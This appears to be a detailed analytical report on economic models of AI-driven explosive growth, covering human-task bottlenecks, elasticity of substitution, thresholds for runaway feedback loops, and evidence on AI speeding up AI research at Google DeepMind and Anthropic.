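Part of the rise in growth in this simulation comes from an assumption unrelated to machines. If people improved by half a percent a year in the past, other changes must have reduced productivity by 0.6 percent a year to bring the total to −0.1. Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag slowly fades to zero. That alone adds as much as 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, while the total increase by 2080 is about one point.

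In the second simulation, income per person rises about ninefold between 2040 and 2050, or 25 percent a year on average. Growth starts the decade at 13 percent and keeps accelerating, so it must pass 30 percent before 2050. In the slower March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, both with full automation and when the human share only shrinks towards zero. Income never becomes infinite if people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks.

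The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, which did not happen, so its dates are best read as years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. The simulation is also milder than Jones's name for it, "Moore's Law Everywhere", suggests. Productivity in computer manufacturing grew by 12.8 percent a year, but the accounting attributes as much as 9 points of this to people and other changes. The simulation uses only the gap in productivity growth between machines and people.

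In both simulations, the 3 percent is a share of all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago, and equals about a sixth of the tasks that people still did in 2023. By the ceiling formula, output per person could rise about 18-fold from its 2023 level before these remaining tasks stopped further growth, even if people's abilities didn't improve. That is enough for eleven years of 30 percent growth. In O'Gara's simulations, growth peaked at between 44 and 60 percent when people kept a remainder of roughly this size, because AI took over everything else within years. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, automating the other tasks takes about a century, so growth never gets near 30 percent.

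### Why one simulation explodes and the other does not

When the human share shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on Φ, Jones and Tonetti's symbol for the strength of the feedback loop. If total output rises by 1 percent and research spending rises with it, the resulting ideas eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. The higher income raises output again, which pays for more research, and so on.

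Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation. A 1 percent increase in output leads to a further 0.95 percent, then 0.90 percent, and the further increases eventually add up to 19 percent. Population growth of 1 percent a year keeps restarting this process, so the long-run growth rate of income per person is

$$g_y = \frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi} = \frac{0.95 \times 1\%}{0.05} = 19\%$$

where n is population growth. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero. In the second simulation Φ is 2.06, so each increase is larger than the one before it and growth explodes even with a constant population.

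A rough formula for the time until the explosion is 1/((Φ − 1)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With g₀ at 4.2 percent, as in the March draft, this gives 23 years. In the full simulation, the explosion takes about 40 years because the shrinking set of human tasks holds back output.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that connects Φ to the historical data:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{p + \theta/(1-\sigma)}{g}$$

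Here g is the growth rate of total output, about 3 percent a year. Under this approximation, the long-run figure of 19 percent is sensitive to small changes in Φ. Long-run growth would be 9 percent at a Φ of 0.90 and 49 percent at 0.98. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.32 is enough to bring Φ to 1, where growth eventually explodes.

The slow growth over the next few decades is much more robust. At a σ of 0.5, Φ would be 1.3, but the rough formula still puts the explosion about 170 years away, starting from 2 percent growth. Davidson's σ of two thirds would bring it to within 60 years. But concentration would then have raised the productivity of the labour term by 5.1 percent a year since 1950. It actually rose by 2.3 percent a year, so people and other changes would have had to reduce it by 2.8 percent a year, which is hard to believe. If σ is that high, automation must have been slower than ChatGPT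 estimated.

The historical data limit θ/(1 − σ) whatever the value of σ. Explosive growth within a few decades therefore requires automation to speed up from its historical pace, and raising σ alone is not enough.

If ChatGPT overestimated past automation by a factor of two, Φ in the first simulation falls to about 0.57 and long-run growth slows further, to 1.3 percent. If people were improving by 1.1 percent a year, as the halved rate allows, Φ is about 0.77 and long-run growth is a little over 3 percent, so growth is not explosive in either case.

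### How Jones interprets the results

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of both. In an essay in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones similarly describes one future in which AI greatly accelerates growth over the next 25 to 30 years and another in which it is "business as usual", and thinks the outcome will probably fall between them. In the "business as usual" future, AI may only keep growth from slowing, as electricity and computers perhaps did before it. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes almost all the weak links.

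That is far below the threshold for explosive growth, but Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also has a professional interest in the subject. According to the essay's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Anthropic approached him about a job after the essay had reached the proof stage, and he has been a paid employee there since 30 June 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which he later wrote with Korinek and other colleagues, includes an extreme case with 15 percent growth by 2030.

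### Tasks that did not exist in 1950

The model has a fixed list of tasks, which leaves out work that nobody did in 1950, such as repairing computers and entering data into spreadsheets. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS.

Jones and Tonetti keep the set of tasks fixed because, with σ below 1, adding a task can reduce output by creating another weak link. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks. It was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, so they left it for future research.

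The omission may matter more for measuring the past. If many of the new tasks are done by people, ChatGPT's list leaves them out and overstates how far the human share has fallen. The true automation rate would then be below 1.7 percent, possibly near the halved rate at which the gap between machines and people disappears. New human tasks could also slow the human share's future decline. But new goods can also replace scarce old ones, as recordings partly replaced live concerts, and a model with a fixed list of essential tasks cannot represent that substitution.

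### Coey and McCluskey on the speed of AI

Coey considers the historical accounting very reasonable but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect fast growth. The model contains nothing specific to AI, and an economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Coey argues that the past three to five years have brought important new information that decades of earlier data do not contain. The data for most individual industries end in 2017.

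AI might also change how research works by helping scientists find and combine earlier results or direct their effort better. Jones and Tonetti set φ, the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, at −2, meaning that past discoveries make new ones much harder. If AI raised φ to −1, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 in the first simulation, and the rough formula would put the explosion about 120 years away. If AI raised φ to zero, Φ would be 2.85 and the explosion less than 30 years away. Coey's point could therefore overturn the result, but only if AI makes research far easier, and so far, as Coey says, the evidence is anecdotal.

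Coey would also add digital workers to the model as a third input, which companies could build through investment. This would ease the shortage of human labour, but the model would treat a digital worker as a machine, which removes a bottleneck only if it can do tasks that machines could not do before. The proposal therefore amounts to expecting faster automation. The second simulation already includes this, although at the pace of the computer industry rather than that of recent AI. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

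McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to carry what they learned from one task to another, so the historical pattern in which each remaining task is slow to automate no longer applies. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. By then, he also expects AI to outperform people at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's hard cases, such as rewiring a building, the economy needs in order to grow. There would still be weak links, but mostly in things like energy. The value of σ for human tasks would no longer matter, because no essential task would need a person.

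He attributes the slow growth in Jones's projection almost entirely to the low σ rather than to the pace of automation. The simulations suggest otherwise, since both use the same σ and growth explodes in only one. But this helps his case, because it means faster automation is enough to produce explosive growth even with a low σ.

In the model, if σ is 0.3 and there are enough machines, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year. That is ten times the average rate since 1950. A decade at that pace would reduce the human share of tasks from 19 percent to about 3 percent.

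McCluskey's main evidence is the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. He asserts that the trend extends to physical work, and cites two projects in which robots learned dexterous movements. The projects make it plausible that software can compensate for clumsy hardware, but are far from showing that robots can rewire houses more cheaply than electricians. By Jones and Tonetti's count, automation slowed slightly after 2000, so his forecast requires a tenfold acceleration that had not appeared in the data by 2023.

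## A model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough

Jones and Tonetti's flywheel is a single loop, from output to research to better machines. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several loops that strengthen one another, with separate ones for AI software and computer chips. In their model, growth becomes explosive if AI does 13 percent of the tasks that workers now do in every sector. "Explosive" here means that growth keeps accelerating, which in the equations leads to a finite-time singularity. It doesn't mean that growth reaches 30 percent by a particular date.

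The 13 percent figure applies when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. For lower values of σ, Davidson and colleagues instead give a condition on how fast automation has to spread.

### How the loops fit together

The model divides the economy into research on AI software, research on chips, all other research, and the production of goods and services. AI does some share of the workers' tasks in each. The amount of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and the quality of the software that runs on them, so an increase in any of the three has the same effect as adding AI workers.

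If σ is 1 and AI does 10 percent of the tasks in a sector, a 1 percent rise in AI labour raises that sector's total labour input by 0.1 percent. In a research sector, the resulting progress depends on the returns to research. Davidson and colleagues put these at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and, like Erdil and Besiroglu, 0.32 for the rest of the economy. At these values, doubling cumulative research makes software twice as good and chips 32 times as good, but raises general productivity by only 25 percent.

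Better software and better chips add to AI labour directly. The other two sectors, production and general research, add to it by raising output. The economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, so when output rises by 1 percent, it buys 1 percent more of them. A 1 percent rise in the labour input to production raises output by 1 percent once firms have built more machines to match. A 1 percent rise in the labour input to general research raises productivity by 0.32 percent. Because labour's share of income is 0.6 in the model, this eventually raises output by 0.32/0.6, or 0.53 percent.

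Write f for the share of workers' tasks that AI does, with S for software research, H for chip research, A for other research and Y for production. The original 1 percent rise in AI labour leads to a further rise, in percent, equal to the left-hand side of

$$f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1$$

If the sum is above 1, each round of the loop adds more than the one before, and growth explodes. If AI does 10 percent of the tasks everywhere, the sum is 0.75. The rounds then add 0.75 percent, 0.57 percent, 0.43 percent and so on, and AI labour ends up about 4 percent higher. That makes the economy grow faster but doesn't make growth accelerate for ever.

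Growth rises steeply as the sum approaches 1. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere is enough to double long-run growth. An initial 1 percent rise in AI labour eventually becomes a rise of about 2.5 percent if 8 percent of tasks are automated, and about 10 percent if 12 percent are. An economy could therefore grow very fast without crossing the threshold. The column also notes that an economy that has only just crossed it may take many decades to reach the singularity.

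### Where the 13 percent comes from

The coefficients add up to 7.53, and 1/7.53 is 13 percent. The condition gives very different thresholds if AI automates only some of the sectors:

| Where AI does workers' tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Everywhere except chip research | 40% |
| Software research only | about 100% |
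| Production only | about 100% |
| Other research only | impossible |

Two thirds of the total comes from chip research. In the column, automating a task there has about ten times the effect of automating one in production. By the condition above, the effect is five times as large as in production and about nine times as large as in other research.

The chip coefficient comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues of how much research it has taken to sustain Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the power of chips. The coefficient is an average over past decades, but the model applies it to any future amount of research, even though chips will eventually approach physical limits. If the returns to chip research fell from 5 to 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 28 percent.

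The software coefficient is a compromise between differing estimates. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) on an earlier version of the model, cites estimates of 0.825 from the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 from other software. At 1.3, automating 77 percent of software research would be enough without any automation elsewhere. At 0.825, even complete automation of software research would fall short, but automating only about 3 percent of tasks in the other sectors would make up the difference.

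### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The sum is 1.33, and the singularity arrives within six years. They describe this as a simple, illustrative calculation, and several of its inputs are unrealistic.

One is the rate of investment, since the equations assume that the economy always spends the same share of its output on chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has actually doubled every seven months since 2022 because companies have spent more on it each year. Six more years at that pace would multiply the stock about 1,200-fold. If the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years, yearly spending would have to rise about 240-fold, from the $200 billion that major AI companies spent in 2024 to nearly $50 trillion, more than a third of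 today's world output. If spending stayed at a constant share of output, the stock would grow much more slowly, at least until AI had made chips much better or the economy much larger.

The simulation also starts with AI doing every task in software research, which no company has achieved. In the model, this research needs only researchers, human or artificial, and no computing power for experiments.

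In the equations, each improvement also takes effect immediately. This matters most for chips, since a better design helps only after someone has built a production line, made the chips and installed them. The 5 percent automation outside software adds 0.33 to the sum, and 0.25 of that comes from chip research. If better chips arrived too late to matter, the sum would be 1.08, which is so close to the threshold that the singularity would be decades away.

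Ord (2026) argues more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such delays prevent a singularity if each trip around a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time. Only a limited number of trips then fit into six years, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite no matter how fast the gains grow. A singularity requires the trips to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first took two years and each later trip took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could shorten the loops without limit.

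This is a good reason not to take the singularity literally, but it doesn't rule out 30 percent growth, because growth can still accelerate for a long time with a fixed delay. In one of Ord's examples, a process that would reach infinity under continuous feedback becomes a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially) when the feedback comes in steps.

### What σ = 1 leaves out

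At σ = 1, AI labour can raise a sector's total labour input without limit. If AI does 13 percent of the sector's tasks and the amount of AI labour rises a millionfold, total labour input rises about sixfold, and another millionfold increase would raise it sixfold again. If σ were 0.5, even infinite AI labour in the same 13 percent of tasks could raise the labour input only a third above what the workers could supply on their own, including the gain from moving displaced workers to the other tasks.

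Davidson and colleagues consider human bottlenecks "an important feature of the economics of AI", and they cite Jones and Tonetti on how bottlenecks make AI-driven growth trail off. The two groups agree about this mechanism and that it matters how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

The strength of each loop depends on AI's cost share, the part of a sector's spending on labour (human and AI) that goes to AI. At σ = 1, the cost share always equals the share of tasks that AI does, so 13 percent of one is 13 percent of the other. When σ is lower, the cost share falls as AI labour becomes plentiful, just as computers have become a small part of business income. With Z for AI labour and L for human labour, both measured in workers, AI's cost share s follows from

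$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{L}{Z}\right)^{(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

For the cost share to hold steady while AI labour grows, f has to rise. Davidson and colleagues' condition is therefore that the ratio of human to automated tasks must fall at least (1 − σ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour. If σ = 0.5, the ratio has to halve every time AI labour quadruples relative to human labour, while if σ = 1 it doesn't have to fall.

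### The threshold at σ = 0.5

Suppose σ is 0.5 in every sector and there is as much AI labour as human labour (Z = L). Explosive growth requires an AI cost share, s, of 13.3 percent, so s/(1 − s) is 0.153. By this report's own calculation, f/(1 − f) must then be the square root of 0.153, which is 0.391, so f, the share of tasks automated, must be 28 percent. This is about twice the threshold at σ = 1.

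If AI labour then doubles ten times relative to human labour, it becomes 1,024 times as large. The ratio f/(1 − f) has to rise by a factor of the square root of 1,024, or 32, to 12.5, which means AI has to do 93 percent of the tasks. We can check this with the formula for the cost share: 12.5 squared is about 157, and dividing by 1,024 gives 0.153 again.

The table shows the share of workers' tasks that AI must do in every sector for other values of σ, including the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

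| AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 1 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13% | 22% | 28% | 36% |
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 13% | 48% | 69% | 87% |
| 1,024 times (10 doublings) | 13% | 74% | 93% | 99% |
| About a million times (20 doublings) | 13% | 97% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, automating a fixed share of tasks is not enough to sustain an explosion when σ is below 1. AI labour grows without limit during an explosion, so the share of tasks done by humans has to keep shrinking towards zero. But an explosion could begin with AI doing a quarter or a third of the tasks, if automation then spread fast enough.

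Bottlenecks make the six-year simulation much more fragile. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs. Such companies employ thousands of human researchers, so they would have about a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour. If people kept 5 percent of the tasks in software research and σ were 0.5, AI's cost share there would be only 26 percent. Software's contribution to the sum would fall from 1 to 0.26, and the total from 1.33 to about 0.59, well below the threshold for explosive growth. If people kept only 1 percent of the tasks, the total would be about 1.23, which is above the threshold.

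### How fast automation would have to be

If AI labour grew only because computing power doubled every seven months, ten doublings would take just under six years. Better algorithms would shorten this. The column cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. If the computation needed to run AI fell as quickly, ten doublings would take about three years.

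At σ = 0.5, AI's share of workers' tasks would have to rise from 28 to 93 percent in that time, across the whole economy. AI would have to take over between a third and a half of the remaining human tasks every year. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines have taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year since 1950.

The comparison is a little unfair to Davidson and colleagues because their condition is relative. If AI labour grew more slowly, automation could be slower too. And if AI's cost share started well above 13 percent, it could fall for a while without stopping the explosion. Still, a boom in AI labour makes the condition harder to meet, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the version with σ = 1.

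### Data as a source of automation

Davidson and colleagues' model does not explain what makes automation spread. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) offer one explanation in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, a machine's productivity at a task depends on how much data exists about that task, and people and machines both produce more data each time they perform it. Doubling the data less than doubles the machine's productivity. Firms use a machine as soon as it is cheaper than a worker.

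When σ is below 1, this works against bottlenecks. A scarce human task has a high price, so people do a lot of it, and their work produces the data that trains machines to replace them. The economy approaches full automation, and wages rise for a time and then level off. By contrast, wages rose 72-fold in the earlier example where people permanently kept 5 percent of the tasks.

The process can be very slow. If the number of machines is fixed, the human share of tasks eventually falls as a power of time:

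$$1 - f \propto t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

where η measures how strongly productivity responds to data. With η at 0.2, the value in Farboodi and colleagues' illustrations, the exponent is −1/4, so the human share halves only when the elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people did 8 percent of the tasks after ten years on this path, they would still do 4 percent after 160 years. In the illustration, automation races ahead until machines do about 95 percent of the tasks and then slows to a crawl.

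This is compatible with the pace of automation that Davidson and colleagues need. Their condition compares automation with the growth of AI labour, which is also slow when the number of machines is fixed. In Farboodi and colleagues' formula, the human share roughly halves whenever machines become twice as productive. At σ = 0.5, the condition requires it to fall by only 29 percent. Automation therefore more than keeps pace, and growth is held back because productivity responds weakly to data.

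This obstacle disappears once the economy can also build more machines. More machines produce more output, which leads to more data and more investment. Farboodi and colleagues prove that a path exists on which output becomes infinite and automation complete at a finite date. For simplicity, they treat all tasks as alike here, but the result can hold with σ well below 1.

So automation could keep pace if a lack of data were the only thing keeping tasks human, which is a big condition. The model assumes that machines become good at anything with enough data, so it leaves out tasks that people keep for legal reasons or because customers want a person. It also assumes that machines can do a little of every task from the start. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that current AI can't do some tasks at all, however much computing power it has, and that companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers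 to produce training data for those tasks. They think this may be only a problem of getting started.

Their model also shows how automation could stay uneven across sectors for a long time. If data from software work is very useful for other software work but not for anything else, software becomes so productive that machines are worth more there than in the rest of the economy. Better learning within software can therefore delay the start of automation elsewhere. This is a problem for a simulation that combines full automation of software research with 5 percent automation elsewhere, because the other sectors might stay near 5 percent for years.

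Companies also have too little reason to fix this. A firm that automates a difficult task creates data that helps other firms, but it does not get paid for it. Farboodi and colleagues find that when σ is below 1, a planner would initially put more machines than the market does into the tasks with the least data. In their simulations, this speeds up automation.

### A test of the speed condition in AI research

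AI research is the only field where anyone has tried to compare the required pace with data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could accelerate by itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The model uses the same formula for tasks as Aghion and colleagues. For progress to accelerate, two things have to improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) and the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks (efficiency).

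Tadepalli expresses improvements in efficiency and capability as returns to research. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling that human tasks place on research doubles over the same period. Both must be above 1, and a high value of one can't compensate for a low value of the other, because human tasks hold research back if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

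Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks from METR's tests to estimate how work is spread between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. About 46 percent of the growth in task length comes from better software and the rest from more computing power, which the model holds fixed.

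The capability returns are 3.45 with σ at 0.61, and would be about 1.9 at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 and about 1.35 even with σ at zero. So on the central estimates, automation is fast enough that human bottlenecks would not stop the acceleration at any value of σ. These estimates imply a very high pace of automation, with AI taking over about 69 percent of the remaining research work each year with no new chips. When people do only a small part of the work and σ is 0.5, Davidson and colleagues' condition would require about 37 percent.

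This is the best evidence so far that automation could be fast enough in some part of the economy, but it depends on a long extrapolation. METR's tasks are short enough for professionals to attempt under timed conditions, and Tadepalli assumes that the same pattern continues for projects of any length. The spread of task lengths is also uncertain. If it is at the low end of its estimated range and σ is 0.3, capability returns would be below 0.8 and human tasks would stop the acceleration. The 13 percent threshold applies to the whole economy, but there is no comparable measurement for nursing, construction or running a chip factory.

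### How uncertain the returns to research are

In Tadepalli's results, the efficiency condition is the more borderline of the two. The central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are too weak to estimate one. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing σ would remove only 2 percent.

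Tadepalli compares the efficiency estimate with others by Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Ho and Whitfill. The estimates measure slightly different things, but each could be used as the software coefficient in the 13 percent model. The last column applies that model's condition, with σ = 1 and no automation outside software research.

| Estimate | Returns to software research | Range | Share of software research AI would have to do |
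|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | impossible |
| Tadepalli, cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |

The threshold for automation in every sector stays between 12 and 14 percent across these central estimates, because most of the feedback comes from chips. The uncertainty about software matters much more for the six-year simulation. With returns of 0.83, its sum would still be 1.16, but at the bottom of the range for chess, the sum would be 0.86 and growth would not explode.

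Some of the uncertainty comes from disagreement over how fast AI software improves. Estimates in Tadepalli's four sources range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 depended on training runs getting larger. If that is right, software would improve much more slowly than it has in the past if the supply of chips stopped growing.

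A shortage of computing power for experiments, which Erdil and Barnett expected to limit software progress, would also lower the returns. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the case where σ between computing power and researchers is below 1. They show that software can then improve explosively only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible. Estimates of this σ range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, so the question is open. Neither Tadepalli's model nor the software research in Davidson and colleagues' model includes computing power for experiments.

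Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, are more optimistic about the returns. They use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. If the returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they call the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and say data are lacking on which tasks will stay difficult and how much those tasks will slow research. Better estimates of the returns would require companies to disclose how they divide their research budgets between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making this disclosure mandatory.

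## AI research as a test of human bottlenecks

AI companies automate their own work earlier than most firms, so they offer an early test of what happens when machines take over most of one kind of task and people keep the rest. AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent by autumn 2025 and later to 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Anthropic puts its own share at 80 percent. If research consisted only of writing code, AI progress should have become several times faster.

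*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes disagreement over what the use of AI in AI research means. Some observers expect it to lead to full automation of that research, and perhaps to a rapid acceleration. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. Findings from two leading companies also appear to conflict.

### Google DeepMind finds no acceleration

Google published a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, with its model of the same name in October 2026. The company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and found that people remain involved even where AI does parts of the work. The work that people still do may set the pace of AI research.

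The Decoder reports that human developers at Google review the code AI writes, so even the automated tasks still take some of their time. This doesn't show how much human work is left, because a reviewer might glance at a change or rewrite half of it.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next systems. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

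Both statements could be true, although the later one sounds like a reversal. A company can release models more often without improving them faster. AI could also be a major source of progress while the total rate stays the same, if other sources are declining. Clancy described the twentieth century similarly, with automation offsetting the growing difficulty of each task. Still, the October report deserves more weight, because a chief executive has reasons to promote the company's methods in an interview.

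### Doing more tasks or doing them better

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (and not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections), modelled this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The gain to research depends on the share of research tasks that AI does and on how productive it is at them. The constant-elasticity formula shows how the two combine. Let f be the share of researchers' time that the automated tasks used to take, and let x be the number of times faster those tasks now go. If researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful, their work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

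$$G = \left[(1-f) + f\,x^{\sigma-1}\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. When it is zero, the formula becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/x), which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Making half the work infinitely fast then only doubles the total. With σ at 0.5, the results are:

| Share of research work that AI does | AI twice as productive | 10 times | 100 times | Infinitely |
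|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

An AI that is ten times as productive as a person at three quarters of research tasks speeds up research slightly more than one that is infinitely productive at half of them. Once AI is very good at the tasks it does, taking on another task helps more than improving at those.

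We can use this to estimate the speed-up Google DeepMind should have expected. Suppose writing code took a quarter of researchers' time and AI reduced that time to zero. If σ between research tasks is zero, the researchers would get 1.33 times as much done. But they also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally and σ between them is 1, research speeds up by the square root of 1.33, or 15 percent. Progress in AI also comes from both better software and larger training runs. If software accounts for half, total progress speeds up by about 8 percent. If σ between research tasks is 0.5 instead of zero, total progress speeds up by 17 percent.

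A lab would struggle to spot a change that small from a handful of models a year, and might not call it significant if it did. Google DeepMind's finding is therefore evidence against a doubling of the pace, but one would also expect it if AI had automated nearly all the coding and little else.

### Anthropic doubles its pace

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine its internal data. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and looked at benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

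The public evidence for this is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

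Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

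That last finding bears directly on human bottlenecks, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. It also notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

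Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

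The best public evidence is that one lab has sped up, probably by between 1.3 and 3 times, and another had not sped up significantly by October. The labs may differ in how much they use AI, or the two assessments may measure acceleration differently.

### How much work AI would have to do

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Larger training runs contribute to progress at their usual rate, so software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the doubling comes from AI. If computing power for experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, labour has to speed up by the square of the software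 speedup, which gives the 4 to 9 range. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace requires an ever-larger speed-up. Cotra guesses that the current speed-up is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge such speed-ups.

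The formula for G gives the least work that AI must have taken over to produce these speed-ups, even if it does that work instantly:

| Speed-up of researchers' work | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 75% | 62% | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% | 80% | 68% |

Because the AI takes time to do its work, the true shares would have to be higher. A tenfold speed-up would mean researchers at Anthropic had already handed over the great majority of what they used to do, not just the coding. Some of the gain could instead come from AI helping people with the tasks they keep, which this way of counting leaves out. Coey raised the same objection to Jones and Tonetti's model.

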